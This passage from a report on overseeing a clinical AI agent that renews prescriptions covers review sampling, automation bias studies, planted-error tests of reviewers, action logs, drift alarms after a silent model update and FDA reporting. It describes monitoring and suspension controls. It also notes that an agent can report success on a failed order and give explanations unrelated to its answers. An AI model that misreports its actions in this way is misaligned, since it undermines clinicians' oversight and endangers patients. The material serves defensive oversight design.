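| Prior review of all 720 | 24 hours | 2.9, before they take effect |
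| Delay | None to 24 hours, depending on how many clinicians open | None to 2.9, before they take effect |
| Retrospective review of 10% | 2.4 hours | 0.3, after they take effect |
| Escalated cases only | No extra time | None |

### How to work out the numbers

Checking all 720 weekly renewals at two minutes each takes 24 hours. Checking a 10% sample, or 72 renewals, takes 2.4 hours. An assumed error rate of 0.5% gives 3.6 harmful renewals a week (720 × 0.005).

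Because 0.5% of renewals are harmful, a random weekly sample of 72 has about a 30% chance of containing at least one harmful renewal (1 − 0.995⁷²). If reviewers recognise only four in five harmful renewals, each check has a 0.4% chance of finding one, and the chance of finding at least one in a week falls to about 25% (1 − 0.996⁷²). At that rate, the first discovery takes four weeks on average, by which time the agent has produced about 14 harmful renewals.

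The same method gives an upper limit on the rate of harmful errors when reviewers find none. Suppose clinicians check 250 renewals, the number Utah requires before a drug group leaves prior review, and find nothing harmful. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so 1.2% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, the renewal agent would make almost nine harmful renewals a week. If reviewers miss one harmful error in five, the limit rises to 1.5%.

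These calculations assume that the sample is random and that errors occur independently at a constant rate, but software errors often come in bursts. If a faulty update caused 20 harmful renewals in one week, a 10% sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one, and reviewers would have about an 81% chance of noticing at least one. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a sudden fault than unrelated errors that occur at a low, steady rate.

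Random sampling also doesn't reduce the clinician time needed to find each harmful renewal, which is about 8.3 hours for both full review and the 10% sample. Choosing cases by risk can find more harmful renewals in the same time. Suppose half of the harmful renewals are among 72 that a simple rule can pick out, such as those for patients with a new diagnosis or a potassium result near the limit. Checking those 72 would take the same 2.4 hours as the random sample and find 1.4 harmful renewals a week. The health system should still check some renewals at random, because whoever writes the rule will not foresee every kind of error.

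### Matching the check to the act

How clinicians should check an agent's work depends on whether staff can undo the action and how badly and quickly an error could hurt the patient. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts review after the fact only where staff can readily reverse the action, there are too many actions to approve individually, and the system detects anomalies before they cause harm. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues said that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where follow-up visits allow corrections, but not in an emergency room.

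The table applies these considerations to the renewal agent.

| Act | Can staff undo it? | Likely harm from an error | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a routine potassium test | Yes, until the blood draw | An unnecessary test | A delay under a standing protocol, with a clinician's signature afterwards |
| Sending a practical message from a template | No, but they can send a correction | Confusion or a wasted trip | Retrospective review of a sample |
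| Renewing lisinopril | Yes, until the patient collects it | Sometimes severe, within hours or over weeks | Prior review |
| Telling a patient to stop a drug | No, the patient may act at once | Sometimes severe and fast | Prior review |
| Handling a dangerously high potassium result | No, lost time cannot be recovered | Life-threatening within hours | An immediate alert to a named clinician, triggered by a fixed rule |

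*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* would require approval of every clinical order before it takes effect. That is stricter than necessary for a routine potassium test, since the worst likely harm is an extra blood draw. For the high potassium result, prior review would be dangerous, because the alert could wait for approval while the patient's heart is at risk.

### Whether clinicians catch AI errors

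Prior review protects patients only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them got the original recommendations, while the other half got versions with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

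Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given recommendations with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1%. The effect on the flawed cases alone was probably larger, because these averages seem to include the three cases without errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, whereas someone reviewing an agent's proposals has to read them.

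Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial therefore doesn't show that training is useless. Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the software showed visual explanations.

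An AI's citations can help clinicians judge its answers or mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. When the AI was wrong and the physician had first been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the sources did not support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought the sources did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the sources were. The result still matters for an agent that links its proposals to the chart, because a link to a real potassium result can make a proposal look sound when the decisive fact is in another note.

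Retrospective review depends on people learning from results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for everyone, and the correct effectiveness rating was 50 out of 100. Physicians rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, but physicians still rated it 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups. The disease and the drug were invented, so trusting the label was partly reasonable. Even so, giving reviewers a list of outcomes may not be enough to make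 them question the agent.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures do not predict performance in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a usable product's would be.

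None of these experiments tested clinicians who approve renewals, and the assumed catch rate of four in five may be too high. If reviewers caught 45% of harmful renewals, about the same rate as the very experienced radiologists, reviewing every renewal beforehand would stop 1.6 harmful ones a week and miss 2.0.

### Fatigue and loss of skill

The better an agent performs, the harder it is for clinicians to review its work attentively. At an error rate of 0.5%, one proposal in 200 is harmful. If five clinicians share the work equally, each reviews 144 proposals a week and sees a harmful one about every ten days. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations without incident will check the next one less carefully.

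Editing data suggest that some clinicians already review AI text lightly. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-drafted notes and signed nearly one in seven without edits. Some drafts need no changes, so these figures don't prove careless review. The commentary's stronger argument is that catching an error in a fluent draft is harder than writing the note, because writing forces the doctor to think through the visit.

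AI-drafted messages to patients pose the opposite problem, because reviewing them properly can use up the time the software was supposed to save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, almost always had to edit them, and did not consistently save time. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context. A health system should therefore time its own reviewers before it budgets two minutes per case.

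Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. A health system could guard against skill loss by having clinicians handle some renewals from scratch. Twenty a week at five minutes each would take only 100 minutes, and would also give the health system decisions to compare with the agent's.

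### Evidence that assisted clinicians do better

The harm studies cover what happens when AI is wrong, but clinicians can still do better overall with AI. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI, which led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from medical imaging. Sánchez reports that a Swedish trial randomised almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support than with the standard reading. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%.

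Results for language models are more mixed. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* notes that in a later trial on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it, but took longer.

Sánchez suggests a plausible but untested explanation for the difference. An imaging tool points to a spot that the doctor can quickly inspect, whereas checking a diagnosis written in confident prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. This favours giving reviewers of the renewal agent's work a screen with the potassium value, its date, the current dose and any new notes, rather than a paragraph of arguments for renewal.

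Good design can make prior review faster and better. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system that interviews patients without giving them medical advice. It drafts a note and a message, and an experienced doctor can edit and approve them or arrange a follow-up consultation. In 60 simulated cases with actors, this process led to better final decisions with the AI than with nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career doctors in its place. The experienced doctors' reviews also took less time than full consultations had in earlier research. Google's researchers tested their own system, and they say the study probably underestimates clinicians, who worked under unfamiliar restrictions.

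Two other studies are mildly reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who hadn't, so the doctors probably weren't copying the assessments. The trial does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong one. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians relied on wrong answers or rejected right ones less often when a model used tools. This may be partly because a more accurate model gives physicians fewer wrong answers to rely on.

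### Testing the reviewers

A low rejection rate can mean that the agent is good or that clinicians aren't really checking its work. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends tracking the rate and treating a figure near zero as a warning. To tell the two explanations apart, a health system can plant a known number of errors in the agent's work and count how many of them clinicians catch.

The trial in Pakistan offers a model that a health system could adapt to daily work:

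1. A clinician outside the review team takes past requests and changes one fact in each, for example by making a potassium result too old or adding a note about swollen lips.
2. The software mixes ten of these cases a week into the review queue, where they look like any other proposal.
3. A technical block stops the planted renewals from reaching a pharmacy, even if a reviewer approves them.
4. The health system records how many the reviewers catch, by type of error, and how many sound renewals they wrongly reject.

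Ten cases a week add 20 minutes of reviewing. The results take time to become reliable. If reviewers catch 16 of the first 20, their true catch rate could be from about 56% to 94%. If they have caught 80 of 100 after ten weeks, the range would narrow to roughly 71–87%.

The mix of planted errors matters as much as the number. A team might catch 95% of outdated tests but only 40% of allergies mentioned in old notes, and an average would hide the missed allergies. Some planted cases should also include a source that appears to support the wrong proposal, since Chanda and colleagues found that physicians were especially vulnerable to such cases.

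Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not which cases contain them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes experiments with a fictitious diagnostic task, in which warning participants about AI errors reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. Planted errors would also raise the share of faulty cases in the queue from 0.5% to almost 2%, which gives reviewers more reason to stay alert. Reviewers may therefore perform better during the test than without it, so the health system should run the test permanently.

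Managers should use poor results to change the screen, the workload or the agent's permissions. If they punish individuals instead, reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting sound renewals, and patients will run out of medicine.

### Missed escalations

If clinicians review only escalated cases, the agent determines which cases they see. If it misreads the date of a potassium test, the request joins the 720 that nobody checks, and clinicians could review all 280 escalations perfectly without discovering the error. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which strong models often overstated their confidence or failed to refer uncertain cases to a clinician.

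A model's missed cases can go unnoticed long after hospitals adopt it. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the false alarms but had no list of the missed cases.

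A missing alert can also make clinicians less watchful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in aviation and other monitoring work, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers without AI, but 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers. A "routine" label on the renewal agent's proposals could have the same effect, so the screen should not show one.

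Clinicians therefore need to review a random sample of the cases that the agent did not escalate. The health system should also run fixed rules on all 1,000 requests, separately from the model, and escalate any patient with a recorded pregnancy, a high potassium result or an overdue test. These rules would catch a misread date but not a reaction described only in a free-text note, so clinicians reviewing the random sample should read the notes in full.

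### Whether a human in the loop is enough

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. It argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who often lack the time to find errors in complex software. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly describes the clinician as becoming "the final filter".

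The arithmetic supports the objection. At a 0.5% error rate, the renewal agent would propose about 187 harmful renewals a year, and reviewers who caught 80% of them would miss about 37. Reducing the agent's error rate to 0.1% would cut the number missed to about seven, as would raising the catch rate to 96%. The experiments suggest that a 96% catch rate is unrealistic, so the developer's work on the agent matters at least as much as the clinician's review.

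Even these figures depend on reviewers being as likely to catch one error as another. But a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary will miss whatever the agent left out.

Disagreeing with the software also has to be easy. Toro-Tobon gives the example of a doctor who considers a thyroid nodule harmless when an AI flags it as suspicious. If the doctor overrides the AI, they have to write extra documentation and risk blame if the AI was right, but accepting its advice could put the patient through an unnecessary biopsy. On the renewal agent's screen, rejecting a proposal should take no more clicks than approving it.

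Some critics argue that physician review can make good AI worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises the JAMA article on autonomous AI that Khosla Ventures hosts. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI collaboration improved results when the humans were better than the model, but worsened them when the model was better. Most of the article's medical evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and two of its four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The finding is still a good reason to measure whether review helps. But a better average score does not show that a model avoids rare fatal errors, and a reviewer who can only approve a renewal or send it back has fewer ways to worsen the result than a doctor who rewrites a diagnosis. Sending a renewal back can still cause harm, because a patient who runs out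 of a blood thinner may have a stroke.

Human review is therefore worthwhile but not enough by itself, and health systems should give clinicians enough time for it. Without the agent, clinicians would spend 60 hours a week handling 720 renewals at five minutes each. With the agent and a proper two-minute review of each renewal, they spend 24 hours, which already saves 36. Cutting each review to ten seconds would save another 22 hours, but clinicians would no longer have time to open the chart.

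## Monitoring an agent and reporting its failures

A clinician who reviews renewals one at a time can catch a wrong dose but is unlikely to notice that the agent now escalates 22% of patients instead of 28%. Someone has to look for such changes across hundreds of cases, using records detailed enough to explain them.

### The record of each action

The access logs required by the data contract show which charts the agent opened and where the data went. A health system that wants to reconstruct a clinical decision also needs to know what the agent did with the data. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends also logging the action that resulted. A useful record would add the software versions, the reviewer and what later happened to the patient. For one lisinopril renewal, it might look like this:

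| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Agent 4.2, the exact version of the foundation model, prompt 17, renewal protocol 3 | Staff can check whether a change in behaviour followed a change in software |
| Data read | Potassium 4.6 mmol/L, 11 months old, as the EHR returned it | The laboratory may later correct the chart |
| Tools called | Each call, with its inputs and the EHR's reply | An order can fail although the agent reports success |
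| Action taken | Proposed a 90-day renewal at 20 mg | A later edit by the clinician should not overwrite the proposal |
| Reviewer | A named doctor approved it after 70 seconds without opening the notes | Staff can tell a misjudged case from an unread one |
| Outcome | Pharmacy dispensed it, next potassium 4.8, no emergency visit within 90 days | Approval alone does not show that the renewal was safe |

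Model providers often offer a general name that points to whichever version is current, so the developer should log the specific version that answered. The software also has to write the record when the agent answers, since running the request again later may give a different answer, and the provider may have retired the old version by then. The record should include the agent's own explanation as weak evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer.

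Storing the record costs little, since 10,000 calls a week at 20 kilobytes each come to about 10 gigabytes a year. Linking actions to outcomes is harder, because a patient may go to another hospital's emergency department and the visit may never appear in the health system's data. The contract should require the developer to copy the record daily to storage that the health system controls, and the health system should keep it as long as it keeps the patient's chart.

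Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI in prior authorisation in six states, shows why the AI's answer and the reviewer's should be recorded separately. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after clinician review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38), which could not have been calculated from the final decisions alone.

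Published research offers little help in judging whether an agent's record looks normal. Fan and colleagues found that studies measure the accuracy of final answers more consistently than tool selection, error recovery or whether evidence can be traced. In *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend continuous monitoring and auditable documentation, but they describe their framework as an unvalidated proposal. A health system will mostly have to compare the agent's current performance with its past performance.

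### Which measures show trouble

The override rate is the share of proposals that clinicians reject. If it falls, the agent may have improved or reviewers may have become less careful. Deliberately adding errors to some proposals, to see whether reviewers catch them, helps distinguish the two. The rate also depends on who is reviewing, since one cautious new doctor can raise it even if the agent has not changed. Asking reviewers to pick a reason for each rejection makes the measure more useful, because the total can stay stable while rejections for one reason, such as "missed a note", jump.

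The escalation rate can fall because the agent overlooks problems or because the requests get easier, for instance after clinics catch up on overdue tests. A steady rate doesn't prove the agent is safe either, because the agent could keep escalating 280 patients a week but choose the wrong ones.

Repeat contacts are messages or calls from the same patient about the same drug, perhaps within seven days. A rise suggests that renewals are failing or that the agent's messages are confusing. But patients who give up or are in the hospital do not make contact again, so an agent that discourages people can have few repeat contacts.

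Adverse events matter most but are slow to reveal a problem. Suppose an average of two of the agent's patients are admitted each month for dangerously high potassium. If four are admitted in one month, the agent might be at fault, but four or more would occur by chance in about 14% of months. High potassium is also a known side effect of lisinopril, so some of these patients would have been admitted no matter who renewed the drug. The health system should therefore review the chart and the action record after each admission, without waiting for a trend.

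Averages can hide differences between patient groups. Suppose 10% of patients need an interpreter, and the agent misses an important fact in 4% of their renewals but only 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 1.3%, which looks harmless. Reviewers who check a random 10% of all renewals would see an error in the interpreter group only about once every three and a half weeks. If they instead checked all 72 of that group's renewals in one week, they should find about three.

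Equal escalation rates across groups can also be misleading. If one group has more kidney disease, a good agent should escalate its members more often, so identical rates may mean that the agent is missing some patients who need escalation. The federal nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health systems to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it does not specify which rates to compare.

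### A model update, from Monday to Wednesday

Suppose 160 of the agent's 280 weekly escalations come from fixed rules, such as a high potassium result, and 120 come from the model's reading of notes and messages. One Monday, the foundation model's provider switches the general model name the developer uses to a new version. The new model is less likely to escalate to a clinician when a patient mentions vomiting, which can cause dehydration and make lisinopril dangerous for the kidneys. Model-based escalations fall from 120 to 60 a week, so total escalations fall to 220 and the agent proposes 780 renewals instead of 720.

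The health system has to distinguish this drop from ordinary variation. A common alarm threshold is three standard deviations from the expected number. For 1,000 requests at a 28% escalation rate, one standard deviation is about 14 (√(1,000 × 0.28 × 0.72)), so a weekly total between about 237 and 323 escalations would not trigger the alarm. The table shows the running totals, assuming 200 requests per working day.

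| By the end of | All escalations, expected and actual | Standard deviations below | Model's own escalations, expected and actual | Standard deviations below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 56 and 44 | 1.9 | 24 and 12 | 2.6 |
| Tuesday | 112 and 88 | 2.7 | 48 and 24 | 3.7 |
| Wednesday | 168 and 132 | 3.3 | 72 and 36 | 4.5 |

If a health system counts the model's own escalations separately, the alarm goes off a day earlier, because escalations from the fixed rules no longer dilute the change. Real requests vary more than this calculation assumes, for example after a holiday, so the health system should set its thresholds from several months of its own data.

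Other measures might not change. If 5 of the 60 extra proposals are harmful and reviewers catch 4 of them, weekly rejections might rise from 43 to 47, but the override rate would stay at 6% because the number of proposals has also grown. Staff would spend two more hours a week reviewing proposals but five fewer on escalations, so nobody would have a reason to complain.

#### Is the change harmful?

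Fewer escalations could be an improvement. Utah's reviewers considered 31% of Doctronic's escalations overly cautious, and at that rate 87 of the agent's 280 escalations would be unnecessary. To check whether the drop is an improvement, the developer can run the old and new models on the same saved requests and list the patients whom only the old model escalated. A clinician could read 60 such cases in five hours. If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the developer can compare the new model only with saved records of the old one's decisions.

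In this example, the clinician finds the five harmful proposals. Reviewers would miss one a week, on top of the 0.7 a week they already missed. The number of harmful renewals reaching patients would more than double, even though a doctor would have approved every one.

#### Who can see it, and who must be told

The model's provider knows that it changed the model but not what happened to lisinopril patients. The reviewing doctors cannot see cases that never reached the escalation queue, and the patients notice only a quicker renewal. The developer has the best view because, with 50 customers of this size, it would receive about 1,250 requests an hour in an eight-hour day, enough to detect the change within the first hour. A health system should require the developer by contract to monitor the agent across all its customers and warn them of problems the same day.

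Without such a clause, the health system may not hear about an update to the foundation model, because no general federal rule requires the model's provider to tell hospitals. A device developer must assess changes for the FDA, but that duty does not require it to notify customers. HIPAA's breach rules do not apply because nobody misused the data.

Inside the health system, whoever sees the alarm should tell the reviewing clinicians, the doctor responsible for the renewal protocol and the committee that granted the agent's privileges. Clinicians should then contact every patient with a doubtful renewal, starting with those who reported vomiting. If the drug has not been picked up, they should also contact the pharmacy.

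#### When to suspend the agent

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that health systems decide in advance what will pause an agent automatically, who may pause and restart it, how staff will do the work meanwhile, and how often to test the switch. For the renewal agent, reasonable triggers would be:

- the action record shows a model version that the health system has not approved
- the agent fails to escalate a patient whom a fixed rule requires it to escalate
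- a patient suffers serious harm and the agent may have contributed
- the model's own escalations move more than three standard deviations from normal and nobody can explain why

In the example, the first trigger would stop the agent on Monday morning, before any statistical check could. It also takes the fewest resources, but it works only if the provider reports the exact version.

If staff checked five measures on each of 250 working days, chance alone would set off about three false statistical alarms a year. That is tolerable if each alarm pauses the agent for only an afternoon. A narrower response may be enough while clinicians investigate. The developer could return to the old model, or the health system could send every request with a new symptom to a person.

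The pause also has to stop every component of the agent. An agent that stops proposing renewals may still have messages and test orders in a queue. Rehearsing the pause can reveal these queued items and show whether anyone is available to take over on a Saturday night.

### Reporting a device failure to the FDA

Part 803 of the FDA's regulations requires hospitals and manufacturers to report certain harms from medical devices. The deadlines below come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* and the list for manufacturers in RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*.

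| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Hospital | A malfunction without such harm | Nobody, though it may tell the FDA | None |
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury | FDA | 30 calendar days |
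| Manufacturer | A malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs immediate action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | FDA | 5 work days |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a hospital to report a death, even without proof, once it has information from any source that "reasonably suggests" the device may have contributed. User error counts too, so a doctor's careless approval does not remove the duty to report. Hospitals must also send the FDA an annual summary of their reports. These rules do not cover physicians' offices, where many prescriptions are renewed.

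An agent that renews lisinopril prescriptions without review is probably a device. Suppose one misses a note about kidney failure, and the patient needs emergency dialysis. If a hospital doctor connects the injury to the agent on Monday 1 March, the hospital has until 15 March to tell the developer. If the developer first hears of the case on 15 March, it has until 14 April to tell the FDA. The FDA could therefore learn of a serious injury 44 days after the hospital did.

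Under *21 CFR Part 803*, a hospital becomes aware of an event when its medical personnel obtain the information. An emergency doctor who sees high potassium in a patient on lisinopril, a familiar combination, has no reason to suspect software, so the hospital's reporting clock may never start. The health system should automatically match admissions against the agent's action records and send any match to someone who knows the reporting rules. For a manufacturer, awareness by any employee can start the 30-day clock, so a developer should train its support engineers to recognise a reportable event in a customer's complaint.

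Malfunctions are difficult to define for an agent. Under the regulation, a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the developer promises only that the agent is "highly accurate", it can argue that an occasional missed escalation is normal performance. That failure is much harder to dismiss if the specifications require the agent to escalate any patient who reports vomiting. Buyers should ask for a list of such requirements before they sign a contract.

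A health system should not count on the developer to file a report when a function is under enforcement discretion, as a proposal to renew lisinopril at the same dose may be.

#### What the FDA's database captures

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE, which was not designed to identify AI errors. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged 108 (25%) potentially related to the AI and could not classify another 148 (35%) because the reports lacked enough information. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for assessing the devices' safety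 and effectiveness.

Both studies mostly concern devices that analyse images or signals, where a report can at least describe a visible fault. An agent's error may be an omission, such as failing to escalate, so its failures will probably be harder to find in the database. Neither study can count unreported events. The absence of MAUDE reports is therefore very little evidence that an agent is safe.

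On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in actual use, with a deadline of 1 December. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists the topics, which include performance measures, data sources, the interaction between people and AI, and what should trigger a reassessment. The FDA said the request did not set new expectations. Its August 2026 discussion paper returned to the subject, but developers still have no general FDA standard for which measures to track or how large a change should concern them.

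### When the software is not a device

If a function is not a device, Part 803 does not apply, and the health system's own quality programme becomes the main safeguard. Section 482.21 of the conditions of participation requires hospitals to track adverse patient events, analyse their causes and act on them. The programme must cover contracted services, which is another reason to list the agent as one. Inspectors can ask what the hospital did about a harmful renewal, but the hospital need not send its analysis to other hospitals that use the same agent.

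Patient safety organisations can share some of what hospitals learn. Congress created the system in 2005 so that hospitals could voluntarily report errors to outside experts. Federal law generally keeps the analysis of those errors confidential and out of lawsuits, but it does not protect the patient's chart or other original records. A hospital should therefore keep the agent's action record in its ordinary systems and send a separate analysis to the organisation. The hospital can give the developer the facts of the failure without disclosing that analysis.

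Many states also require hospitals to report certain kinds of serious harm, which can include a death from a medication error, whether or not software contributed. Clinicians and patients can report to the FDA voluntarily. None of these reporting routes reliably collects near misses, such as the four harmful renewals a week that reviewers catch in the update example. As a result, perhaps only the developer would know that near misses at different hospitals had a common cause.

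### The federal label that ends this month

Until 28 December 2026, a federal rule gives hospitals some information to compare with an AI tool's performance. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for EHRs, and hospitals need certified EHRs for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including its intended use, training data, validation, performance and plans for monitoring. The software's developer also has to manage the tool's risks.

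HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the definition covered technology that learns relationships from training data and produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations, whatever the level of risk. But the EHR company had to supply the information only for tools it provided as part of its certified product, so an agent that a hospital bought separately from another developer could fall outside the requirement.

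ONC proposed removing these duties in December 2025 and has now done so in a final rule known as HTI-5. GAO confirms that the rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and mostly takes effect on 28 December. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 proposed, but still ends the labels and the risk-management requirement. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule already address the safety of algorithms.

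The first reason is true but doesn't account for the label's main use. Most commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams were the ones who needed the information. The appeal to the FDA is even weaker, because many of these tools are not medical devices.

ONC was more cautious about privacy and security. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor's newsletter that favours the rule, reports that the department kept all 13 privacy and security criteria after providers objected that they would otherwise have to verify the features themselves. Small and rural providers, who have little power to negotiate contracts, were especially worried. The same argument applies to information about AI. A large health system can write the 31 items into its next contract, but a 20-bed hospital may have to accept the developer's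 standard terms.

The old list would be incomplete for an agent anyway. A buyer should add the agent's escalation rules and the details it needs for credentialing, and should require the developer to update the answers with each release.

### Voluntary standards from the Joint Commission

As federal requirements shrink, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, are promoting voluntary ones. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the non-binding guidance that the two organisations issued in September 2025. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment. According to the trade magazine 24x7, it also calls for policies on local validation and monitoring.

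CHAI has since published more detailed playbooks. *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that the certification followed in June 2026. Hospitals without Joint Commission accreditation can also apply, according to MedWrench. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) says the programme assesses an organisation's governance and does not certify individual AI products or uses.

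A certified hospital has therefore shown that it has a process for monitoring AI, which is worth having, but not that its renewal agent is safe. A developer should not cite a customer's certificate as evidence that its product is safe. The guidance on safety events could eventually be more valuable than the certificate, because hospitals using the same agent could learn from one another. But reporting is voluntary, so it will help only if enough hospitals take part.

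### Can a small hospital do this?

Many hospitals did not test even simpler AI locally. In the 2023 survey data used in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with stronger finances and those that built their own models were more likely to make these checks. The figures are now three years old and do not cover agents.

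A smaller hospital would also take longer to detect a failure, even if it hired an analyst, because it has too few patients. A hospital with 100 renewal requests a week would normally see 28 escalations. After the model update it would see 22, which is well within ordinary variation for so few cases. At the three-standard-deviation threshold, it would need about five weeks to detect the drop that the larger health system found in three days. It would still need almost three weeks if it counted the model's own escalations separately.

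Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, has said the guidance should be usable by hospitals "no matter their resource level" (quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*). Small hospitals can adopt its policies, but they need data from other organizations for the statistics. The developer can pool results from all its customers, or a larger health system can monitor the agent for its smaller partners. An independent monitor would be preferable where one exists, since the developer has a commercial reason to explain away a bad result.

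Even a small hospital can refuse unannounced model versions, run 50 saved test cases after every update, review each serious potassium result, and name someone who can switch the agent off. If it cannot do these things, it should use the agent only to gather chart data and have a clinician decide each renewal.

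## Working out who answers for harm

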